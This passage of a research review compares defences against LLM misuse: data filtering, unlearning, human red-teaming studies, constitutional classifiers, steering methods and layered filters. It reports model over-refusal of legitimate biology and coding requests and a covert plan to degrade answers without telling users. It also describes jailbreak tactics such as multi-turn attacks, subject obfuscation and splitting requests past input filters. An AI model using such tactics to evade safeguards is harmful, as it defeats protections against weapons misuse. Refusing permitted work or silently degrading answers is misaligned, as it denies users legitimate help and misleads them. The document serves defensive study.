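Like unlearning, these methods can do little about insults and biased judgements, which need no rare knowledge. In two studies cited by O'Brien and colleagues, models trained on data without toxic or harmful text, and then given safety training, were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers behind those studies suggested that a model has to learn what harmful behaviour looks like to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of the same models and found that filtering didn't consistently help against fine-tuning either. Their hypothesis, which fits the results so far, is that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with a harmful request.

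Many dangerous subjects depend on both specialised facts and general knowledge. Cybersecurity draws heavily on ordinary programming, so a model that writes good software may be able to work out attacks it never read about. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. The strongest evidence for filtering training data comes from biology and medicine, where specialised facts matter more, so it may not apply to cybersecurity.

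A filtered model also needs to respond sensibly to questions about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

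## Human red-teaming and safeguards in deployed systems

Most of the attacks in the experiments so far were automated or came from fixed lists of prompts. A person can work out why a request failed, change the subject and return to the request several messages later. Human red-teaming tests how well such tactics work by having people attack a system and report what they find. It costs far more than an automated test, so developers have run most of the large exercises, usually on filters.

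### Expert attackers with a chat window

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) also included an unlearned model. The study came from Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers. Nearly all of the attackers had tested at least three leading models before those models were released. In the study, they could use only a chat window, but could send as many messages as they liked.

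The main experiment used 240 HarmBench requests and four defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, now an old model. Up to three people independently attempted each request, with 30 minutes each. An attempt counted as a success only if the attacker, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all judged the answer harmful. The researchers also ran six automated attacks, each limited to a single message. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. The combined column counts a request as a success if any of the six automated attacks succeeded.

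| Defence | Best automated attack | Six automated attacks combined | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet | 0 | 0 | 70.4 |

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave safely while the trainer disturbs its activations. DERTA is refusal training that covers the whole answer instead of only its opening words. Cygnet is a commercial model from Gray Swan AI that uses circuit breaking, and its developers produced its automated scores themselves.

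People succeeded more often than the combined automated attacks on all three open defences, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. Their successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average. Circuit breaking failed on more than half the requests here, although no attack on Llama got past it more than 7% of the time in the ripple-effect experiment. Cygnet looked safer than the open version of circuit breaking in the automated tests, but people broke Cygnet more often.

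Some of the gap comes from the number of messages rather than human skill. About 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, and the automated attacks were limited to one. People could also adjust how randomly the model chose its words. But two of the automated attacks used the model's weights, which the people never saw. Li, Han and colleagues didn't have people attack the undefended Llama, so the study can't show how much protection each defence added.

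### Why people succeeded less often against RMU

For the unlearning test, the researchers applied RMU to the same Llama model and turned 43 of WMDP's biology questions into open-ended ones. The attackers had no technical background in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short, so the researchers let them choose their questions and take as long as they wanted. The researchers ended the test after 240 hours in total and marked the answers by hand.

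Human red-teamers had a success rate 25.6 percentage points higher than the six automated attacks combined and 39.6 points higher than the best single attack. But they succeeded less often than they did against any of the HarmBench defences, where their lowest rate was 51.7%. Since an attack's success rate can't be below zero, the human rate must have been between about 40% and 51%, or 17 to 22 of the 43 questions.

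Those successes show that RMU had left at least some of the answers in the model, because people without the expertise are unlikely to have supplied them. Several red-teamers also commented that particular words set off gibberish, and that obfuscation, a family of attacks that disguises the subject, worked much better than fictional scenarios, which had worked well for them on other models. This fits the detector that Łucki and colleagues found inside RMU's model. It also suggests that the knowledge was still there, since disguising the subject would not have brought it back if it had been removed.

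The failures are harder to interpret. The model may have forgotten the information, but Li, Han and colleagues suspect that the attackers needed more expertise. Successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average, so even 22 of them would account for less than eight of the 240 hours. Most of the time presumably went on failed attempts, where a biologist might have known what to ask next.

The original model may not have known all the answers either. Che and colleagues measured its accuracy on WMDP biology at 70%, which is what a model would score if it knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25). If the 43 questions were typical, an attacker could have got about 60% of the answers from an unprotected model, and the red-teamers recovered most of that. This is a rough estimate, but it makes the lower success rate weak evidence of forgetting. The study doesn't report the obvious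 control, in which the same people would put the same questions to the original model.

Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing the success rates for HarmBench and biology because the questions, time limits and marking all differed. Many HarmBench requests also require only fluent writing, while each biology question required a specific fact.

The attackers found the RMU model unusually hard to jailbreak, and one called it the most challenging they had seen. But they also complained that it broke down on harmless questions, and one couldn't get it to discuss topics "even remotely adjacent to the target harm".

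### Thousands of hours against a filter

Anthropic has put far more human effort into testing filters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two classifiers to filter out help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. A language model without refusal training wrote example requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples and added known jailbreaks, then fine-tuned one classifier on requests and the other on answers. The output classifier updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through without making the user wait for the whole answer to be checked.

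Their main concern was universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker who can get past a filter only some of the time may not get far. If each of ten steps had an independent 60% chance of yielding a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But real attackers can retry failed steps and may manage with partial answers.

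Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports submitted answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, though nine answered more than six at that standard. No report answered more than five questions in full detail.

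Many of the partial successes may also have been less useful than their scores suggest. An automated grader compared each answer with a list of expected points, and the attackers learned to score highly by eliciting very long answers or asking innocent-looking versions of the question.

However, the filters that people attacked in this exercise were far too strict to use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The much smaller drawbacks that the paper is known for belong to a later version, which had smaller classifiers and a constitution covering only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested that version with automated attacks, including 5,681 that used techniques left out of its training. The attack success rate was 86% with refusal training alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a rate of 4.4% with the filters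 added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

The paper also compares refusal training with filters on the same attacks, which is rare. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts against the model with successive layers of protection.

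| Protection | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Refusal training | 14 |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2 |
| Refusal training, input filter and output filter | 0.5 |

Refusal training removed about an eighth of the successes, and the filters removed nearly all the rest. The success rate was low even without protection because attackers had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters. They had also written the prompts for a model that already had refusal training, which probably makes refusal training look weaker than it would against a fresh set of attacks. The filters had the same disadvantage but still blocked most of the prompts.

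A public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025 ended the record of no universal jailbreaks. It had eight levels of questions and 339 active participants. The system held for five days, but four people eventually passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### A cheaper and stronger successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the paired filters again and found 13 serious weaknesses, including four universal jailbreaks that took an average of 27 hours to discover. Some attacks spread a request out so that the input filter missed it, and others disguised the answer so that it looked harmless to an output filter that couldn't see the request.

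Such attacks can also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The raw success rate therefore overstates how much help an attacker gets by evading the filter this way. But because the loss differed between the two attacks, someone may find a third that reduces accuracy very little.

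The researchers' main change was an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It needed more compute, so they put a lighter classifier in front to decide which conversations needed further checking. In the final version, this first classifier was a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the model's internal activations. The model has already computed those activations, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combined the two scores.

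In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Computation is shown relative to that of the paired filters.

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (%) | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073 |
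| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The large saving in computing is credible. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to computing, down from 23.7%. The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the paired filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. At the two-stage system's rate, the expected number is 1.7, so finding one does not indicate further progress.

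Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. That is considerably less than the 4,720 hours spent on the 2025 prototype, which had also survived its first test. The two-stage system gives another reason for caution, because nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system, but don't say which of them, if any, found those jailbreaks.

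Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is about 32% when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found in their test of the paired filters. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. These rates are all low, but they are shares of all traffic. Most people never ask about pathogens or toxic chemicals, so a biologist could meet refusals far more often. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful.

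The successor paper doesn't repeat the test that gave attack success rates of 86% and 4.4%, so there is no direct before-and-after comparison for the new system. The closest figure is for the probe alone, which missed about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Unlike the bounty hunters, the attackers in those exchanges had no chance to adapt to the probe.

### What protects the leading models

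By late 2026, Anthropic was using filters to give the public and approved users different levels of access, which WMDP's developers had proposed doing with unlearning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's published safety tests, adds that the two differ only in that Mythos has more permissive safeguards.

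Unlearning can't explain why Fable withholds help that Mythos gives, because they have the same weights. Anthropic could still have removed some material from both, for instance by filtering the pretraining data. Even if it did, the model kept a great deal of biology. In one exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 people working on a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) thought they couldn't have finished it within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

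Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system visibly switches the user to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than simply refusing. Legitimate users still get an answer, but the system's security then depends partly on the older model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests of the later Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Testing Fable's filter or main model in isolation would have missed those failures.

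Anthropic has also adjusted the filters quickly. In July 2026 it added a classifier to block a jailbreak that had led the US government to impose export controls on the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier stopped that technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure covers one known attack, so it is little evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one.

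A month later, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The size of the cut suggests that most of the earlier blocks had stopped requests Anthropic was willing to answer.

Fable and Mythos share their weights, so comparing them gives an unusually clean measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks done through typed commands, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that intervened in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Running identical attacks on both versions could also measure protection, but only for all of Fable's extra safeguards together, on top of the refusal training that both versions share. A deployed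 system has no version with only one layer switched on, so its overall record can't show which layer is responsible for its protection.

Developers also decide how much to reveal. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their filters for security, which is reasonable but makes the system harder for outsiders to assess. More troublingly, when Anthropic released Fable 5, it announced that it would reduce the model's effectiveness on some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. The methods included rewriting the prompt and using steering vectors, which shift a model's activations as it runs. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after strong criticism. Steering isn't unlearning, because it leaves the weights unchanged, but a user or an outside tester could have mistaken its effect for missing knowledge.

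OpenAI has used a similar arrangement of filters. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its 2025 systems first used a fast classifier to check whether a conversation concerned a high-risk subject such as biology. If it did, the systems ran a second check that used more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead of topics. The description of OpenAI's systems predates GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's leading model in late 2026, and doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 also relies on unlearning.

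### Models that anyone can download

Because these filters are separate from the weights, publishing Fable's weights would amount to publishing Mythos's. A company can filter an open-weight model on its own website, but anyone can avoid the filter by downloading the model.

This matters more as open-weight models improve. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that China had embraced such models and that researchers thought this was closing its capability gap with the United States. Developers of open-weight models have a stronger reason than Anthropic to use unlearning or data filtering, but that doesn't mean they do.

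The Scale AI study is a better guide to open-weight models than the tests of Constitutional Classifiers, because most of the defences it tested were built into the weights and had no separate filter. Someone who downloads a model can use the same conversational attacks without a provider noticing repeated attempts or closing the account, and can tamper with the weights if those attacks fail.

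## Side effects, running costs and combined defences

A provider that keeps its model's weights private can use any of these defences, or several together, so its choice depends partly on their side effects and running costs. Legitimate users may have requests refused, find knowledge missing or wait longer for answers, while the provider pays for training, computing and repairs.

### Harmless requests that a filter blocks

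When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It therefore blocks 950 harmful requests and 0.005 × 999,000 = 4,995 harmless ones, so the harmful share of everything it blocks is

$$\frac{950}{950 + 4{,}995} \approx 16\%$$

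If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, that share would fall to about 2%, with no change in the filter.

A filter's false alarms don't fall evenly across topics, so a low overall rate can still cause serious problems for some users. For example, a filter with a false alarm rate of 0.5% would block 5,000 of a million harmless requests. If 10,000 of the million concern biology and all the false alarms fall among them, the filter blocks half of the biology requests. Biologists would then find the service nearly unusable, while other users would be unaffected.

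Claude Fable 5 had roughly this problem when Anthropic released it in June 2026. A small unsigned test, seconds0.pages.dev's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave it 15 MMLU questions from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked all 15 on high-school biology (including one about natural selection in giraffes), 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. They blocked none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. The samples are too small to give more than rough percentages, but the pattern fits Anthropic's statement in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

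The company has since loosened the safeguards. Besides the 85% cut in biology blocks, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Without the starting rates, these reductions don't show how often a biologist or programmer still gets blocked. Part of the cybersecurity reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities.

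Over-refusal can also push people towards models with weaker safeguards. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models about a laboratory technique used in diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The earlier Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, scored the answers between 60% and 85%. One of the two highest-scoring answers cost five cents. Quick both wrote the question and marked the answers, and one example isn't enough to rank the models. It does show that users could get the information Opus 5.5 withheld from a model that anyone can download.

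### Over-refusal when a defence steers the model

Some defences adjust the model's activations or its choice of words while it writes, without changing its weights. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, compared eight such defences, including their own, on three small open models. The tests used seven jailbreak attacks and two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, XSTest and OKTest.

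Their method, TERM, monitors how widely the model spreads its attention over the text so far. If $p_i$ is the share of attention on token $i$ out of $K$ tokens, the measure is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

which is 0 when all the attention is on one token and 1 when it is spread evenly. TERM compares this value during the answer with its value at the end of the user's prompt. If attention stays more diffuse than it was there, TERM shrinks or reverses the change that one layer makes to the activations.

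The table gives percentages for two of the models. The attack success rate (ASR) is 100 minus the defence success rate that Dang and colleagues report, averaged over the attacks. The refusal columns average the refusal rates on the two sets of harmless prompts.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B, ASR | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless refused | Gemma-2-9B, ASR | Gemma-2-9B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 5.6 | 69.7 | 13.7 |
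| ROSE | 20.1 | 9.5 | 49.1 | 18.3 |
| Self-CD | 45.0 | 6.3 | 68.4 | 14.8 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 23.4 | 8.6 | 58.4 | 16.7 |
| Surgical | 24.3 | 17.6 | 21.0 | 9.4 |
| InferAligner | 28.1 | 19.5 | 29.3 | 25.6 |
| CAST | 36.6 | 5.0 | 65.9 | 18.1 |
| AdaSteer | 8.1 | 2.1 | 14.1 | 7.2 |
| TERM | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.7 | 6.8 |

Both models had their lowest ASRs with AdaSteer and TERM, and also refused fewer harmless prompts than they did undefended. The effect of a defence on over-refusal depended heavily on the model, though. Surgical tripled over-refusal on Llama and reduced it on Gemma, while AdaSteer raised it from 5.0% to 8.9% on the third model, Qwen2.5-7B. On the newer Gemma3-4B, TERM cut the ASR from 57.3% to 36.7% but raised over-refusal from 8.7% to 11.7%.

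Small design choices also had large effects. When Dang and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's prompt, TERM still had an ASR of only 6.3% on Llama, but it refused 77.8% of the harmless prompts. A developer who measured only attacks would have seen a slightly weaker defence and missed that it had become unusable.

The low attack success rates are provisional because Dang and colleagues left adaptive and multi-turn attacks for future work. The over-refusal figures are probably more reliable, since ordinary users don't adapt their questions to get around a defence.

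### Knowledge that unlearning takes from everyone

When a filter blocks a legitimate question, the user can see that and look elsewhere, but an unlearned model may give a poor answer without warning. RMU, for example, reduced an older model's virology score to the level of guessing. Gibberish is easy to recognise, but NPO's fluent, false answers are more dangerous because a student or doctor may believe them. Developers can instead train the model to refuse such questions, as in Safe Unlearning, but this can bring back over-refusal.

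*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes another possible side effect, which is that a model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities in detail might fail to recognise and avoid similar ones. A company that used it to write software could then get less secure code, again without a refusal to show that something was wrong. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't measure it. A filter avoids the problem because the main model keeps its knowledge. However, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper and colleagues) points out that the provider may then have to keep the information it wants to suppress so that the filter can recognise it.

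Their main objection is that it is hard to decide what to remove. High-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, but removing all of it would be far too broad. The danger also depends on the user. Someone who already has instructions may only need the model to explain a difficult passage or supply one missing detail that is innocuous by itself, and unlearning can't prevent people from putting such harmless-looking answers to harmful use.

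In the chemistry example, Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a molecule's formula isn't enough to make it, so a developer could still keep general chemistry in the model and remove rarer practical knowledge. The data-filtering experiments suggest that this can work for specialised biology, but cybersecurity is harder to separate from ordinary programming.

The argument about the missing detail counts against every defence, since refusal training and filters also have to handle requests that look innocent. It is a good reason to reject any guarantee of safety, but a defence that makes attacks harder can still be worthwhile. Filters have an advantage here because a provider can combine them with information about who is asking and what else they have asked, while unlearning affects every user of a model alike.

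### Delay, computing and repair

Refusal training and unlearning add no computation to each request once training is finished, but defences that run alongside the model do. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that some of these defences run the model repeatedly on altered versions of a request, and others call another language model as a judge. TERM needs only one pass and kept 94.3% of the undefended model's speed, generating 45 tokens per second. A 500-token answer would take 11.1 seconds instead of 10.5.

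Commercial classifiers can require even less extra computation. Anthropic estimates that its latest design adds about 1%, so a provider would save little by choosing unlearning instead. Users may still notice a delay. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone researching diabetes complained of a slow secondary check on every turn of a conversation, though this is one person's unmeasured impression.

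Filters are also quicker to repair. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier 18 days later, on June 30. In the meantime, the company suspended both models for all users because it couldn't check their nationalities in real time.

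The new classifier used in the repair flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company adapted its classifiers to new threats. Anthropic also found that every other model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. On that evidence, programmers put up with more false alarms so that Fable would withhold something other models could provide. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, but its draft scale for rating jailbreaks would apply the same principle to any model, giving the lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do.

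Repairing an unlearned model means choosing new examples, changing the weights and testing the whole model again. Barez and colleagues warn that the losses accumulate because each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have damaged. In Pan and Wang's Llama experiment, three rounds of RMU left general knowledge close to chance. A mistake in pretraining data filtering takes even longer to fix, since it may require a new training run. Current unlearning methods haven't removed knowledge thoroughly enough to avoid repairs for each new jailbreak, though supporters can argue that a model without the knowledge wouldn't need them.

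### Letting a vaccine laboratory or security team through

Some legitimate work looks almost identical to misuse. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. Security teams break into their own company's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Reading the request more accurately won't separate these cases from misuse, because the difference lies in who is asking and why.

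A provider with filters can relax them for chosen users. Anthropic was already exempting some customers from its output classifiers in 2025, after manually vetting their legitimacy and information security, according to its report on its safeguards. It now has separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. For everyone else, it planned to block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) on Fable 5 until it could better limit access to "known good actors".

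OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists vaccine and diagnostic development among the approved uses of a similar programme. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and show that the research fits their institution's mission. Once approved, they must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

Vetting can also exclude legitimate researchers. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some beneficial research, but it offers relief only to selected institutions with service agreements. In the forum thread, a user objected that many scientists in small laboratories pay for personal accounts and can't get enterprise access. At launch, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so a vaccine laboratory elsewhere had to use a weaker model.

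*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that providers sort sensitive knowledge by subject and level of risk, refuse ambiguous requests by default, and unlock each category for users who pass a suitable check, such as proof of identity or a biosafety certificate. A laboratory could then get help with its own work without gaining access to unrelated categories.

Unlearning affects everyone who uses a model, so a provider would need the two versions that Li and colleagues proposed. This is more practical than it sounds, because OpenAI already reserves a separate life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, for vetted organisations. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the model's use in defending against biological threats. The modular training that Roland and colleagues developed could reduce the cost by producing several versions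 from one training run.

Separate models also have a security advantage. Fable and Mythos share their weights, so an attacker who gets past Fable's extra safeguards may reach abilities meant for Mythos users. If the public model really lacked the knowledge, a jailbreak would expose much less. Neither arrangement protects against an attacker who steals an approved user's account.

### Why some combinations work better than others

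A provider can also put several defences in series, so that an attack has to get through all of them. Return to the service with 1,000 harmful requests. The filter lets 5% of them through, and the model behind it would answer 10% of harmful requests if there were no filter. If passing the filter has no bearing on whether the model answers, the combined ASR is

$$0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.5\%$$

or five requests. But suppose the requests that pass the filter are also the ones the model tends to answer, and it answers half of them. The combined ASR is then

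$$0.05 \times 0.50 = 2.5\%$$

or 25 requests. The filter and the model are no worse than before when tested separately. The model would still answer 100 of the 1,000 requests without the filter, but 25 of those 100 are now among the 50 that the filter misses. In the worst case, the model would answer all 50, and its refusal training would add no protection at all.

| Of the 50 harmful requests that pass the filter, the model answers | Successful requests | Combined ASR |
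|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5% |
| Half | 25 | 2.5% |
| All | 50 | 5% |

Testing each layer separately can't show how well the layers work together. In Luo and Han's tests of combined filters, multiplying the attack success rates for the input and output pairs gives about 5% for prompts written by another model, close to the 4% they measured. For disguise templates, it gives about 11%, but the measured rate was 16% to 20%. The calculation is rough because each goal got several tries, but it suggests that the disguises often defeated both pairs. A determined attacker will look for such weaknesses, so testing with a fixed set of prompts may make a combination look stronger than it is.

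Layers protect better together when they fail for different reasons, because an attacker then needs a separate way past each one. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may miss the same disguised request, but an output filter can still catch a recognisable answer to a request that the input filter missed. Monitoring after the event differs from filtering because every extra attempt gives the provider more evidence. Anthropic combines classifiers with refusal training and analysis of past misuse for this reason, and accepts that no single layer is perfect.

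RMU may add less protection to an input filter than expected, because the same disguise could plausibly get past both. Human attackers in Scale AI's study did better against RMU when they disguised the subject of their requests. Pretraining data filtering fails when an attacker supplies the missing text, so circuit breaking was a useful addition to O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model.

Someone with access to the weights can run the model without the provider's filters, account checks and monitoring, so these layers all fail at once, however independent they were when the model was used through chat.

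Extra layers also add to over-refusal. Suppose one layer wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless requests and another refuses 2%. If their mistakes are independent, the combined system refuses 2.49% of harmless requests. If the second layer also refuses every harmless request that the first does, the total is only 2%. Ideally, then, the two layers would miss different harmful requests but wrongly refuse the same harmless ones.

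### The defences compared

In this table, "chat" means that the attacker can only send messages, and "weights" that the attacker has a copy of the model.

| Defence | Cost to legitimate users | Cost to the provider | Exceptions for trusted users | Attacker access | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Refusals, concentrated in sensitive subjects | Some computing on every request; quick to repair | Relax the filter for them | Useful against chat; absent once someone has the weights | Anything recognisable in the request or answer |
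| Refusal training | Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | More training for each repair | Usually need another version | Some protection against chat; tampering removes it | Anything the developer's policy forbids |
| Steering during generation, such as TERM | Varies widely between methods and models | About 6% slower for TERM; more for methods with repeated passes | Switch it off for them | Tested against fixed chat attacks; can be removed with the weights | General harmful requests |
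| Circuit breaking | Some refusals and garbled answers | More training for each repair | Need another version | Strong against many automated chat attacks, weaker against people; tampering removes it | Harmful text in general, or a chosen subject |
| Unlearning, such as RMU or NPO | Lost neighbouring knowledge; nonsense or invented answers | Training and full retesting; damage can build up over rounds | Need a complete second model | Mixed results against chat; tampering usually restores the knowledge | Specialised facts |
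| Pretraining data filtering | Missing knowledge of the subject and its neighbours | A new training run | Need another model, or access to the missing text | Protects against chat and some tampering; fails if the attacker supplies the text | Precise facts found in few documents |
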